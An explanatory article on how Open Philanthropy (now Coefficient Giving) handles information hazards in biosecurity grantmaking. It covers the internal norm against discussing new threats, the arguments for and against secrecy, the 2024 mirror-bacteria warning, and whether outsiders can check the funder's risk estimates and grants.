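# Information Hazards and Secrecy in Open Philanthropy's Biosecurity Grantmaking

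## The funder, information hazards and the norm against discussing new threats

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is an American grantmaking organisation and a major funder of biosecurity, the effort to protect people from dangerous pathogens that arise in nature, escape from a laboratory or are released by an attacker. Its biosecurity staff avoid publicly describing the particular threats that worry them most, and they encourage newcomers to do the same. They fear that a description detailed enough to persuade a sceptic could also help someone who wants to cause a catastrophe. Critics object that this leaves outsiders with no good way to check whether the staff have judged the danger correctly or spent the money well. The dispute also matters outside the organisation, because Coefficient Giving funds much of the research, training and advocacy through which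 other people learn about biosecurity.

### The program

According to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page, the work began five years before COVID-19, which puts its start around 2015. The program has since made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million. The page lists a team of eleven, headed by Andrew Snyder-Beattie. According to Coefficient Giving's profile *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*, he was previously Director of Research at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, where he built up research on biosecurity.

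Coefficient Giving's biosecurity spending is rising. In its *Request for Proposals*, which closed on 11 May 2026, the staff expected to direct more than $100 million that year, over a third of the total on the fund page. They asked for four kinds of work: equipment and methods that keep people from inhaling pathogens, safeguards and rules for risky technologies (including AI), advice to governments, and training for people entering the field.

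Open Philanthropy publishes the recipient, general purpose and size of its grants, but its staff withhold details about specific threats. Its grant list includes $6.53 million for the Council on Strategic Risks and about $5.1 million for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, both policy organisations, and $4.6 million for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, received $4 million in general support and $3.43 million for its Nucleic Acid Observatory project. Universities and drug companies also received grants. The University of Pretoria received $754,525 to study far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that can disinfect shared rooms, and Eradivir received $1 million for an influenza antiviral.

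*Biosecurity Organizations*, a page on the online reference Longterm Wiki, dates Open Philanthropy's change of name to Coefficient Giving to November 2025. It describes the funder as dominant in the part of biosecurity that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. People in that part of the field care most about global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs). A GCBR is the risk of a natural, accidental or deliberate biological event so large that it overwhelms the ability of governments and societies to respond. *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reserves the term for events that threaten humanity's long-term course. Coefficient Giving describes COVID-19, which caused tens of millions of excess deaths, as far from the worst case.

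### What makes information hazardous

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when people spread true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes rumours and propaganda because it covers only true information. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) applied it to the life sciences. Snyder-Beattie, who now runs the program, was one of the paper's five co-authors. In this setting the term refers more narrowly to information that makes a biological catastrophe more likely.

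Lewis and colleagues doubt that anyone can divide biological knowledge into safe and dangerous. Much of it is "dual use", meaning that the same finding can help both a doctor and an attacker. The hazard depends partly on who might misuse the finding. If the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, they probably know the easy things already, so publishing them mostly helps defenders. But many attackers in a large, unskilled group may never reach even an easy insight on their own. The hazard also depends on how much the finding adds to what is already widely available. A finding matters less if many others needed for an attack are still missing, and the one hardest to discover matters most.

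Hazardous information can be an idea, a technical detail, or a pointer to something already in print.

The idea that a certain kind of harm is possible may be dangerous even without instructions. Lewis and colleagues give the example of a 2001 paper by Australian researchers on a modified mousepox virus. The researchers had been looking for a way to control mouse populations, and found that their virus killed vaccinated mice. Because mousepox is related to smallpox, some experts thought the paper gave an idea to people who should not have it. Others thought it helped defenders by showing that they could not rely on a vaccine alone.

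Someone would need technical detail to act on an idea. In 2013 a research team reported a new type of botulinum toxin that they believed existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They published the discovery and withheld the genetic sequence. This kept the sequence from attackers, but it also prevented most other laboratories from working on a treatment. When outside laboratories got samples of the organism, their results contradicted the original reports on both how different the toxin was and whether antitoxins worked against it. Lewis and colleagues treat the episode as a warning that too much caution can make it harder to find out how large a risk is.

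An attention hazard is the risk of drawing attention to dangerous information that is already public but obscure. Lewis and colleagues point out that a prominent dispute over whether a paper should have been published can create this hazard, because it shows attackers which approach experts fear.

Withholding information because it could help someone build a weapon differs from ordinary confidentiality. A funder may keep quiet about a rejected applicant, a reference call or a donor's plans out of privacy or tact, or because writing things up takes time. Outside readers can't easily tell the two kinds of silence apart, because they find nothing in either case.

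Lewis and colleagues want scientists to think about hazards before an experiment rather than just before publication, to ask how much a result would help good and bad actors, and to release it in whatever way most disadvantages the bad ones. They do not recommend secrecy in every case, but they lean towards caution when the degree of hazard is uncertain, because underestimating it can do far more harm than overestimating it.

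### The written guidance

*Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, by Chris Bakerlee and Tessa Alexanian, appears to be the fullest public statement of the norm. Bakerlee is an associate program officer on Snyder-Beattie's team and holds a doctorate in evolutionary genetics, according to his Coefficient Giving profile. Alexanian works in biosecurity but is not a grantmaker. The May 2024 version is Will Saunter's adaptation, made with their permission for a pandemics course run by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. Snyder-Beattie and Gregory Lewis, first author on the 2018 paper, were among the colleagues who commented on the text.

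Three of Bakerlee and Alexanian's six recommendations concern what people talk about. They ask readers to avoid brainstorming new ways to cause harm with biology, including by "red-teaming", which means playing the attacker to find weaknesses. They also ask readers to base any talk of threats on well-known history, such as smallpox, the 1918 influenza or the Soviet weapons program. Finally, they steer effort towards broad-spectrum defences, which work against many pathogens and so require little thought about any one of them. Their examples include detection systems that sequence all the genetic material in a sample, and a stronger Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

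The other recommendations are about conduct. Bakerlee and Alexanian advise people to consult others, ideally senior ones, before taking a significant step alone, and they count a blog post or a hackathon as significant. They also advise people to intervene kindly when a conversation drifts towards hazards, to use the reading list, and to ask for help when unsure.

Bakerlee and Alexanian suggest several ways to intervene. A participant can interrupt and say that they feel uncomfortable, or reframe the question around a historical case. They can also change the subject without giving a reason, because an explanation might itself point to the hazard. Or they can let the moment go, since "you have to pick your battles", and speak to someone afterwards. Bakerlee and Alexanian admit they have no great general advice for cases where both people have thought about the costs and benefits and still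 disagree about how risky something is.

They then list topics they consider generally safe to discuss, which they had checked with experienced colleagues. The list includes the organisms that states developed as weapons in the twentieth century and the fairly common accidental releases of dangerous agents from laboratories. It also includes the mousepox research and one of the two papers behind the bird flu controversy of 2011 and 2012, when a US advisory board recommended against publishing work on a strain that could spread between mammals. Experts once argued over these last two findings, but discussing them is now considered acceptable. This follows from the reasoning of Lewis and colleagues that one more discussion adds little to what everyone in the field already knows.

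Several entries have a limit attached. For example, it is fine to mention that some companies that make DNA to order do not screen their customers and orders adequately, but a list naming those companies would be an information hazard.

The clearest case is an imaginary respiratory virus that Bakerlee and Alexanian call "SARS-CoV-X". They give it a fatality rate of 99%, the contagiousness of measles, resistance to every current vaccine, and six months in which a carrier infects others without showing symptoms. Newcomers may discuss all of these properties, but not speculate about the biology that would produce them. This is a black-box scenario, a hypothetical threat described by its effects without the biology.

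Much planning is still possible under this restriction. A group can ask how many respirators a city's water and power workers would need, or whether a health service that waits for sick patients would notice such a virus in time. But it cannot discuss in much detail whether anyone could make the virus, which bears directly on how much money the threat deserves. Bakerlee and Alexanian expect this limit to matter less than one might think, because in their experience historical examples were mostly enough for setting priorities.

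They allow for exceptions, writing that it will sometimes be right to carefully disclose a specific threat to a few people who could build a defence against it, though usually later in a career. They generally discourage small trusted groups from red-teaming in private, partly because it is hard to know whom to trust. They also don't want to frighten working scientists, and write that a researcher whose project has about as much potential for misuse as the typical life sciences thesis "probably shouldn't panic".

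Someone who does come across a worrying possibility should raise it privately. Bakerlee and Alexanian provide a form for contacting Bakerlee, which can be used anonymously, another for contacting Snyder-Beattie, and an email address for Alexanian, who takes general questions. They ask people to leave the hazard itself out of the first message, so that both sides can first arrange a more secure channel, such as a phone call. Bakerlee has made the same offer on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where he posts as cwbakerlee.

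### How binding the norm is

Bakerlee and Alexanian describe their document as a work in progress that "does not constitute an official policy". They aim it at people relatively new to biosecurity, in settings such as reading groups, and say the case for engaging with hazards changes when a person is well placed to use the information to reduce risk. They also write that they are "pretty sure" some seasoned colleagues would reasonably disagree with parts of it. That seems right, since the mid-career and senior experts interviewed for 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* disagreed over whether current practice is too conservative or not cautious enough. BlueDot, which distributes a recording of Bakerlee and Alexanian's guidance, tells listeners that reasonable people disagree about the right degree of caution.

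Snyder-Beattie has put the matter a little more firmly. Murphy (2021), a first-time poster on the forum, argued in *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* that a pandemic was very unlikely to kill everyone, because people in shelters, on submarines and in remote places would survive. Snyder-Beattie replied within three hours. He agreed that the question was important for setting priorities, and added that "we have policies/norms against publicly brainstorming information hazards". He said that anyone worried about such a risk could contact him privately to discuss responsible disclosure. "Norm" fits the evidence better than "policy", because he did not say who "we" were or link to any document, and Linch, the commenter whose remark he was picking up, had described a strong belief among many people with biosecurity expertise without mentioning any rule. Linch personally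 thought that on balance people should share more.

Snyder-Beattie follows the norm in his own writing. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, he argues that defenders cannot count on assumptions about how dangerous a pathogen might be. He says he knows of numerous cases that he "won't describe publicly" in which such assumptions failed, and instead uses Soviet examples that are already public and often cited.

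The funder does not appear to have published a formal policy on information hazards or a standard grant condition about them. In the 2026 call for proposals, staff explain who may apply, what work they want and how long a decision should take, but they set no terms on what grantees may publish. Individual grant agreements could still contain such terms. Even without them, an employee's suggestion to check with senior people before publishing a blog post probably carries more weight than its modest wording implies, because a young researcher who hopes for a grant has reason to listen to the field's largest donor.

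Other institutions have written more formal procedures. Guidance from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) under the International Bio Funders' Compact advises funders to assess proposed life science research for the risk of accidents and deliberate misuse before they fund it. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out a disclosure procedure for the Meselson Center, the biosecurity group at the research organisation RAND. A project leader fills in a short form before submitting a proposal and a longer one within eight weeks of starting work, then repeats both at the end. Scores for likelihood and consequence place the project in a risk category. Recommendations vary by category and include unrestricted release, withholding methods or data and, in rare cases, stopping the work. The organisation's leaders review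 the answers, and an independent body oversees the judgement. Bakerlee and Alexanian leave the same decision to a conversation with a senior colleague and don't ask anyone to record the reasons.

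## The argument for withholding threat details, and a case where disclosure won

Bakerlee and Alexanian base their advice on four premises: publicity can prompt attackers, early disclosure is harmful even if the idea would surface later, details do little to help defenders, and individuals should not decide alone. Much of the criticism comes from inside the field. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, who were helping to organise a biosecurity summit planned for February 2020, wrote an Effective Altruism Forum post called *Bioinfohazards*. They listed the risks of sharing information and the risks of secrecy, and concluded that effective altruists had sometimes been too quick to shut discussion down. Several of the experts 80,000 Hours interviewed, whom it identifies only by number, go further.

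### Publicity can prompt attackers

The main evidence here is a 1999 email from Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda. In the passage Bakerlee and Alexanian quote, he wrote that al-Qaeda became aware of biological weapons only when its enemies drew attention to them by "repeatedly expressing concerns that they can be produced simply". Expert 11 offers a parallel from the early 1940s, when the mere fact that an atomic bomb was possible was among the most closely guarded secrets. Crawford and colleagues argue that well-meaning researchers might give attackers ideas, because researchers probably far outnumber would-be bioterrorists and are often better educated, so they are likely to think of more.

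But the email is weak evidence for secrecy about details. Al-Zawahiri was responding to people who kept saying that such weapons were easy to make, and he mentions no technical description. Expert 5 draws nearly the opposite lesson from such cases. A story about building a weapon in a garage in two months may well inspire an attacker, but an honest account, in which the work takes years, costs a great deal and probably ends in arrest, should deter one. Expert 9 adds that an adversary capable of exploiting new biotechnology can already read the scientific literature, while someone without the skills would struggle to use a new idea.

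The skill needed to make these weapons may fall, which would weaken Expert 9's argument. Crawford and colleagues point out that publishing the smallpox genome did little harm at the time, because nobody could yet print DNA cheaply. Nobody can withdraw an idea once it is public, so for Expert 9 to be right, the idea has to stay useless to unskilled people for decades. Expert 5's point is stronger, since a writer can stress how hard these weapons are to make without describing a new one.

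### Early disclosure is costly even if the idea would surface later

Expert 3 objects that people independently rediscover ideas all the time, and that serious threats will arise whether or not anyone discusses them. If so, withholding details mainly deprives defenders of help. Bakerlee and Alexanian reply that rediscovery can take a long time. Darwin worked out natural selection about twenty years before Wallace did, and when Thomas Henry Huxley heard the idea, he felt stupid for not having thought of it himself.

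They quantify the value of delay in an example they call contrived. In it, a weapon design accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years. If everyone keeps quiet, the design will become widely known in exactly 10 years, leaving 20 years of exposure. Disclosing it today would increase the exposure by half, to 30 years. If risk grows in proportion to time, they write, disclosure could raise the overall chance of a global biological catastrophe in those 30 years by 2.5 percentage points.

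The last step treats a share of the risk as a probability. Call the total risk R. The design contributes 0.05R over 20 years of exposure, so over 30 years it contributes 0.05R × 30/20, or 0.075R. The difference is 0.025R, so the total rises by 2.5% of its original value. If the total is 10%, it rises to 10.25%. That increase of 0.25 points would still be a terrible result of one disclosure, but it is a tenth of the increase given in the example. The increase would be 2.5 points only if the design by itself had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

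The example also leaves out any benefit of disclosure. If disclosure leads people to build defences that cut the yearly risk from the design by a fraction c, it breaks even when 30(1 − c) = 20, so c is one third. The table assumes a total risk of 10%.

| What happens | Years of exposure | Design's contribution to the 30-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure; the design surfaces in year 10 | 20 | 0.50 points |
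| Disclosure now, with no new defences | 30 | 0.75 points |
| Disclosure now; defences cut the yearly risk by a third | 30 | 0.50 points |
| Disclosure now; defences cut the yearly risk by half | 30 | 0.375 points |

This test is lenient towards disclosure because it assumes that nobody would build those defences after the design surfaced in year 10. If people would build equally good ones just as quickly at that point, publishing now starts the same process ten years sooner and adds ten years of exposure. Early disclosure is worthwhile only if it offers something that waiting can't, such as a period in which defenders can act on the information and attackers cannot.

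### Details help defenders little

Bakerlee and Alexanian contrast biology with computer security, where someone who learns of a flaw can usually patch it. Weaknesses in biological systems are often vastly harder to fix. They also think that for many threats the best response is one that people should be preparing anyway. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the funder's program, gave an example of such a response in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. A reusable rubber-type respirator filters out about 99% of particles whatever the pathogen is, and it can be stored for 20 years. If two people both wear one that also filters exhaled air, their combined protection is a factor of 10,000.

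Some defenders do need specifics, though. Expert 5 says that people who screen orders for synthetic DNA have to judge whether a sequence could be dangerous, but governments tell them about only some of the sequences that cause concern. Expert 5 calls this probably the best argument against the whole idea of information hazards, because the screeners are treated as untrusted outsiders. Crawford and colleagues add that scientists may carry on with risky work because nobody has warned them. They cite a graduate student in the early 1970s who mentioned her laboratory's plan to use a virus to carry bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. Another scientist objected and raised dangers that the laboratory had not fully thought through.

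Snyder-Beattie's own budget gives the critics some support. He told 80,000 Hours that most of it goes to prevention, including better DNA screening and safeguards on AI models. Such work usually depends more on knowing what to look for than a respirator does.

Bakerlee and Alexanian would tell only the people who can use the information. Expert 6 describes the practice: national security professionals may get a detailed account, the wider biosecurity community a more general one, and the public perhaps no mention of misuse at all. That would help the DNA screeners, if governments agreed to it. But sharing details selectively means accepting that they can matter a good deal, and it works only when the people who need the warning are few and easy to identify. Bakerlee and Alexanian themselves think one very public disclosure about weak DNA screening was probably worth it. They cite a 2006 *Guardian*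 story in which journalists ordered fragments of a viral genome.

### Individuals should not decide alone

Even if disclosure is sometimes right, someone has to judge when. The unilateralist's curse is that when any one of many people can act alone, the one who most underestimates the harm is likely to act. Bakerlee and Alexanian imagine twenty-four people who each discover a hazard and keep quiet, and a twenty-fifth who spreads it irreversibly. If each of the 25 has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%.

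Crawford and colleagues give a real case of someone overriding a collective decision. In 1997 a rabbit disease began to spread in New Zealand shortly after the government had refused to approve it for pest control. The authorities believe that farmers smuggled it in.

Expert 7 distrusts the people a newcomer would be expected to consult, and says that a few people in biosecurity have used concern about information hazards to gain a great deal of power. Where Expert 7 knows enough to evaluate their reasoning, they make too many errors to deserve that kind of trust. Their accounts of the threats probably contain severe mistakes that nobody outside the group can find. Expert 7 still keeps the secrets, because being cooperative and trustworthy matters in the field.

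That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to publish alone, but it doesn't answer the complaint about who gets consulted. The curse is a reason to seek several independent opinions, but people who share a funder, training and a reading list may all make the same mistake. Requiring everyone to agree would create the opposite problem, since the most alarmed person would then decide.

A senior colleague may also advise silence for reasons that have little to do with weapons. Gregory Lewis, commenting on the post by Crawford and colleagues, agreed that people should discuss difficult cases with someone else. But he wrote that the main motive for discretion in the field is often, and perhaps usually, political sensitivity rather than information hazards. He said many topics are delicate, and established experts worry that inexperienced newcomers will cause offence.

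### How the warning about mirror bacteria became public

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms that test all four premises. They would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems rely heavily on molecular shape to recognise invaders. Many scientists therefore fear that people, animals and plants would fail to detect mirror bacteria, and that the bacteria could persist in the environment.

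The worry about mirror organisms was public long before anyone acted on it. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* traces it to 1992, when scientists warned in *Science* that such organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. Yet in February 2019 some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation and chose mirror bacteria as a leading candidate. The foundation awarded $4 million for work towards mirror cells that year. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes one participant, the synthetic biologist John Glass, recalling that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room.

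Open Philanthropy was looking into the same subject privately. Accounts differ on who raised it first. Ornes reports that someone in the funder's biosecurity group suggested it, and that in 2019 the organisation began funding research by Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist, on biosecurity issues that included mirror life. Zimmer (2024), in the *New York Times*, reports that Esvelt took his concerns to the funder's staff. Both may be right, if the staff proposed the topic and Esvelt later returned with his concerns, but neither article confirms this.

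In February 2022 Esvelt described his fears to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, at a restaurant outside Washington, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and none of them could reassure him. The group grew to include Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had shared the 2019 grant. By late 2023 the group was asking experts to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Early in 2024 Relman and James Wagstaff, of Open Philanthropy, presented the argument to Glass, who said he started "feeling ill" as they went through it.

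Later that year the scientists briefed the White House, the United Nations and several governments. Thirty-eight of them published a warning in *Science* on 12 December 2024, along with a 299-page technical report, and called for a ban on research that could lead to such an organism. Adamala and her colleagues gave up their own work on mirror cells.

### Why publication made sense in this case

The technical report concedes that publishing draws attention to something destructive and is not always the best way to reduce a threat. It gives two reasons for publishing in this case.

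Well-intentioned scientists would probably have built mirror bacteria if nobody had warned them. Several laboratories wanted to, and public funders were paying for the early steps. The premise that details do little to help defenders therefore fails in this case. The scientists themselves had to change course, and they were spread across several countries and disciplines, so warning a few of them privately would not have reached the rest. They also needed enough detail to be persuaded, because the danger depended on facts about immunity that synthetic biologists mostly did not know.

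Broad-spectrum defences would have been a poor substitute for the warning. James Smith directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that studies the risk with support from Coefficient Giving and others. In a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that respirators and protected buildings should help against mirror bacteria, but that mRNA vaccines, in which governments have invested heavily, would not work.

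The other reason is timing. The report's authors judged that making mirror bacteria within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, so a warning would give attackers very little they could use soon. Meanwhile, scientists and governments could agree on which enabling technologies to avoid or monitor. The premise that early disclosure adds much risk therefore fails here. In the weapon example, exposure begins on the day of publication, but the yearly risk from mirror bacteria starts near zero. Ten extra years of public knowledge therefore add little risk, and defenders can use those years to keep it low later.

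Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the near-agreement among scientists not to build mirror bacteria had cut the risk of a release over 50 years by perhaps "a factor of two, factor of four". He also said his estimate of the chance of extinction from them had fallen from between 1% and 2% to about 0.25%, a factor of four to eight. The two answers don't quite match, he did not derive either of them, and he has an interest in a success that his program helped to pay for. But even the smallest of these reductions, a halving, is larger than the one-third cut needed to break even in the worked example.

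The premise that publicity can prompt attackers still stands. Smith now worries most about malicious actors, since he doubts that any well-meaning scientist will go ahead. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes the geneticist George Church as saying that someone "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work. The case strengthens the premise that individuals should not decide alone, because almost three years of consultation took place between Esvelt's conversation with Relman and publication. The group also asked specialists from other fields to find the flaw, which partly answers Expert 7's complaint.

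None of this applies easily to a threat that a small team could create today and that no respectable laboratory wants to build. A public warning would have no well-meaning builders to dissuade, and attackers could use the information immediately.

### Criticism and developments since 2024

Publication also let outsiders dispute the danger. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington argued that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones, and doubted it was wise to raise an alarm so early. Ornes reports that others have pointed out that the immune system already recognises some sugars in both left- and right-handed forms. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor,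 backed a moratorium in CISAC's *Health Policy Forum* without accepting that mirror life would end all life on Earth. Snyder-Beattie is also uncertain, putting the chance that a release would be catastrophic above 10%, but not necessarily above 80%.

Smith argues for acting despite the uncertainty because scientists can resume paused research if the danger turns out to be small, but they can't undo a discovery. Bakerlee and Alexanian apply the same reasoning to publishing hazards. Some of the authors have worried about side effects. One told Stanford University (2024) that the report could add to a general fear of biotechnology, but thought it better to have such fears in the open.

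Institutions have mostly sided with the warning. UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders have said they will not pay for research leading to a mirror microorganism. In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) called the emerging consensus a rare chance to stop a global threat before it exists. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board issued a brief on the risks. In *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, Nield (2026) reported in November that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life.

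Agreement on the goal has not led to agreement on rules, and Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found that prevention was proving harder than one might expect. The main dispute is how far short of a living cell research should stop. Adamala would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, the structures that would make a mirror cell's proteins. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science and wants to keep working towards mirror ribosomes, because they might produce useful medicines more efficiently than chemists can.

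## Whether outsiders can check the priorities, claims and grants

Outsiders could examine the mirror bacteria report. When the details of a threat stay private, they have to judge the program by whatever remains public. They may want to check how large the risk is, whether the program has chosen sensible defences, or whether a particular grant was a good one. Secrecy about threats makes the size of the risk hard to check, but it explains much less of what is missing from the public record of grants.

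### The size of the risk

In 2023, while writing a series of posts arguing that effective altruists exaggerate the danger, the philosopher David Thorstad approached senior people in the movement, including some who work in biosecurity. They told him they could not describe the threats because the details were an information hazard. He then suggested that they take their concerns to a leading government health agency, or even the CIA, for independent evaluation. By his account, they refused. One of them said they understood why he could not believe them without a detailed argument, and that they could accept that.

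Thorstad does not name these people, so readers can't tell whether any of them worked for Open Philanthropy. Their refusal to give him the details fits the norm, since a sceptical philosopher would not use them to build a defence. Their refusal of government review is harder to justify, because health and intelligence agencies employ people to assess such threats in confidence. The scientists worried about mirror bacteria briefed the White House the following year.

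Without the details, Thorstad (2023) examined the public arguments in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*. He reports that leading effective altruists put the chance of an existential catastrophe from biology by 2100, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, at between 1% and 3.3%. The philosopher Toby Ord gave one of the highest figures, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. Ord relies on facts that sceptics also accept, such as the Soviet weapons program, laboratory escapes and the spread of cheap biotechnology, but Thorstad found that these fall well short of supporting his figure. Thorstad also notes that Snyder-Beattie and a co-author had published estimates, many of them orders of magnitude lower. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie put the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at about 1% to 3%.

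In response to Thorstad, one reader pointed out that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, and that nobody could have empirical evidence of this yet. Another objected that he had inferred a sceptical consensus among experts from a handful of groups. These objections do not undermine his main point, that the public arguments do not establish a risk of 1 in 30. But if people with better arguments have a reason to withhold them, their silence is only weak evidence that the risk is small.

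One of the threats he could not be told about may since have become public. In 2023 a small group was still consulting privately about mirror bacteria. If his contacts had this threat in mind, there was a serious argument behind their silence, which 38 scientists later signed. But a threat that people chose to publish is poor evidence about the threats they keep secret.

The funder's public alternative is to estimate the risk without studying particular threats. In May 2022 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for research on how likely a biological catastrophe is. Damon Binder and Snyder-Beattie, who wrote the call, advised against threat assessment, meaning research into specific ways to cause a catastrophe, because they thought its harms usually outweighed its benefits. They asked instead for base rates, such as how often states and terrorist groups have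 sought weapons of mass destruction, or how often pathogens have leaked from state weapons programs.

Binder and Snyder-Beattie used two black-box scenarios to test whether a proposal was relevant. In both, scientists publish a paper in January 2025 that inadvertently outlines an agent capable of killing hundreds of millions of people. In one scenario, making the agent would take ten biologists with doctorates two years and $10 million, which is within reach of a state or a large terrorist group. In the other, one such biologist could make it in two years with $1 million. They wanted to know how many times a year someone would create and release the agent, by accident or on purpose.

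Some of their suggested projects would examine people's willingness to do this through questions that don't involve biology. Researchers could ask experts which countries would seek nuclear weapons if a whole program cost $10 million and needed only ten scientists. They could measure how quickly tactics such as plane hijacking spread among terrorists after one or two successes, or how often states fail to keep weapons secrets.

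The staff expected to spend between $500,000 and $2 million. Open Philanthropy later recommended $1,391,169 for research under Kathleen Vogel at Arizona State University, for the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and for several individuals. A reader of the forum copy of Coefficient Giving's call asked whether the results would be public and was told there were plans to publish them. But the award notice lists no publications, so anyone who wants the results has to look for them grantee by grantee.

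Vogel's part is the easiest to trace. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, lists two grants totalling $709,499 for her research on the use of chemical and biological weapons by apocalyptic groups and in assassinations. It does not say whether the money came from the same call. Vogel co-wrote a 2024 chapter on state-sponsored assassinations and has a related article forthcoming. Both match the subject of the grants, but an assassination is very different from the release of a pandemic agent.

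Other people have published base-rate estimates that readers can check. *Forecasting accidentally caused pandemics* starts from the 1977 flu pandemic, which most experts attribute to research gone wrong, and optionally counts COVID-19 as a second case. It estimates how much risky research the world does from reported laboratory accidents, the number of maximum-security laboratories, and the number of virology papers. All three fit growth of about 2.5% a year. The model gives a 56% chance of at least one accidental pandemic in the ten years from 2024, or 76% if COVID-19 counts. The author thinks the model probably overestimates the danger, partly because laboratory safety has improved since the 1970s. The paper links to its code, so readers can change the assumptions and run the model again.

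Base rates still leave room for judgement. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, forecasters in a large tournament disagreed about the base rates for most questions. They doubted the accuracy of the statistics and were unsure which period of history to count. One reader calculated from the tournament's results that superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, put the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens at about a seventh of the risk from nuclear war. Subject experts put it at nearly twice the nuclear risk.

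Even perfect base rates would not be enough, because the risk also depends on whether the agent can be made. Let *p* be the chance that an agent like the one in the scenarios becomes possible to make, and *r* the yearly rate at which someone would release it once it is. The yearly risk is *p* × *r*. Both scenarios assume that *p* is 1, because the paper has already appeared, so only *r* is left to estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that base rates fix *r* at 0.5%. The yearly risk is then 0.01% if *p* is 2% and 0.25% if *p* is 50%. Over 30 years, the totals are about 0.3% and 7%.

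Two people can therefore agree on every base rate and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of 25. How far past weapons programs got and what they spent provide some evidence about *p*. But anyone who thinks new technology has made *p* high is relying largely on details that the norm keeps private, so outsiders can check about half of the calculation.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a more recent public model intended to narrow the gap, uses comparable past events, case studies and a survey of forecasters to estimate risk from tests of AI models. It gives the author's range alongside the reviewers' median answers, so readers can at least see how far informed people disagree.

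One biosecurity commenter argued that the remaining uncertainty mostly doesn't matter, because few people outside effective altruism would dismiss a catastrophe merely because some of humanity would survive it. That argument works well for a health ministry but less well for Open Philanthropy, because these numbers determine how much it prioritises biosecurity over other causes, according to Binder and Snyder-Beattie.

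### The choice of defences

In 2023 the biosecurity researcher Nadia Mir-Montazeri argued that secrecy was also leading to worse choices about what to work on. She disclosed that a scholarship from Open Philanthropy's biosecurity program paid for her research. The funding gave her a reason to avoid criticizing the program, which makes her criticism more credible.

Mir-Montazeri wrote that junior people defer to Open Philanthropy's staff without being able to examine their conclusions, because the staff are especially cautious about information hazards and have too little time to explain their reasoning to newcomers in private. A researcher who commented on her draft described a "gospel" of a few approved ideas, and was tired of people asking whether they would be working on protective equipment or ultraviolet light. Mir-Montazeri thought that policy advice suffered too. One of her mentors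 told her that advocates who can't give their full reasons can't invite scrutiny, and that this makes outsiders suspicious.

A far-UVC light researcher gave some support to this in a reply. They had preferred technologies with little potential for misuse, partly to avoid keeping track of what they could say, and suspected that riskier work might have done more good. The norm affected their career without anyone having to forbid anything.

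The evidence that secrecy caused a backlash is weaker. When a reader later asked for examples, another commenter linked to critical articles but described them as suspicion or criticism rather than a backlash. The reader had one example in mind but doubted that it was about withheld details.

Mir-Montazeri used the example of stockpiling powered respirators, which use a fan to push filtered air to the wearer. Buying enough for 80 million people, or 1% of the world's population, would cost $40 billion at $500 each, not counting storage, and they last only about five years. She argued that spending on this scale needs a strong case that a catastrophe could do irretrievable damage and that the equipment would prevent it. Making that case requires a detailed understanding of the threats.

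Snyder-Beattie's 2025 cost estimate was far lower because he proposed a simpler device. He told 80,000 Hours that reusable respirators for all of Norway would cost about $50 million. Norway has about 5.6 million people, so that is roughly $9 per person. He also said he could wear his own respirator for six months without changing the filters.

The difference in price affects how much anyone needs to know about the threat. Snyder-Beattie cited an estimate from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, that a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 has a 50% chance of happening within 25 years, which works out to about 2.7% a year. At that rate, a respirator pays for itself if its benefit per person in each pandemic is at least its yearly cost divided by 2.7%. The table leaves out storage and distribution costs.

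| | Powered respirator | Reusable respirator |
|---|---|---|
| Price per person | $500 | about $9 |
| Shelf life | 5 years | 20 years |
| Cost per person per year | $100 | about $0.45 |
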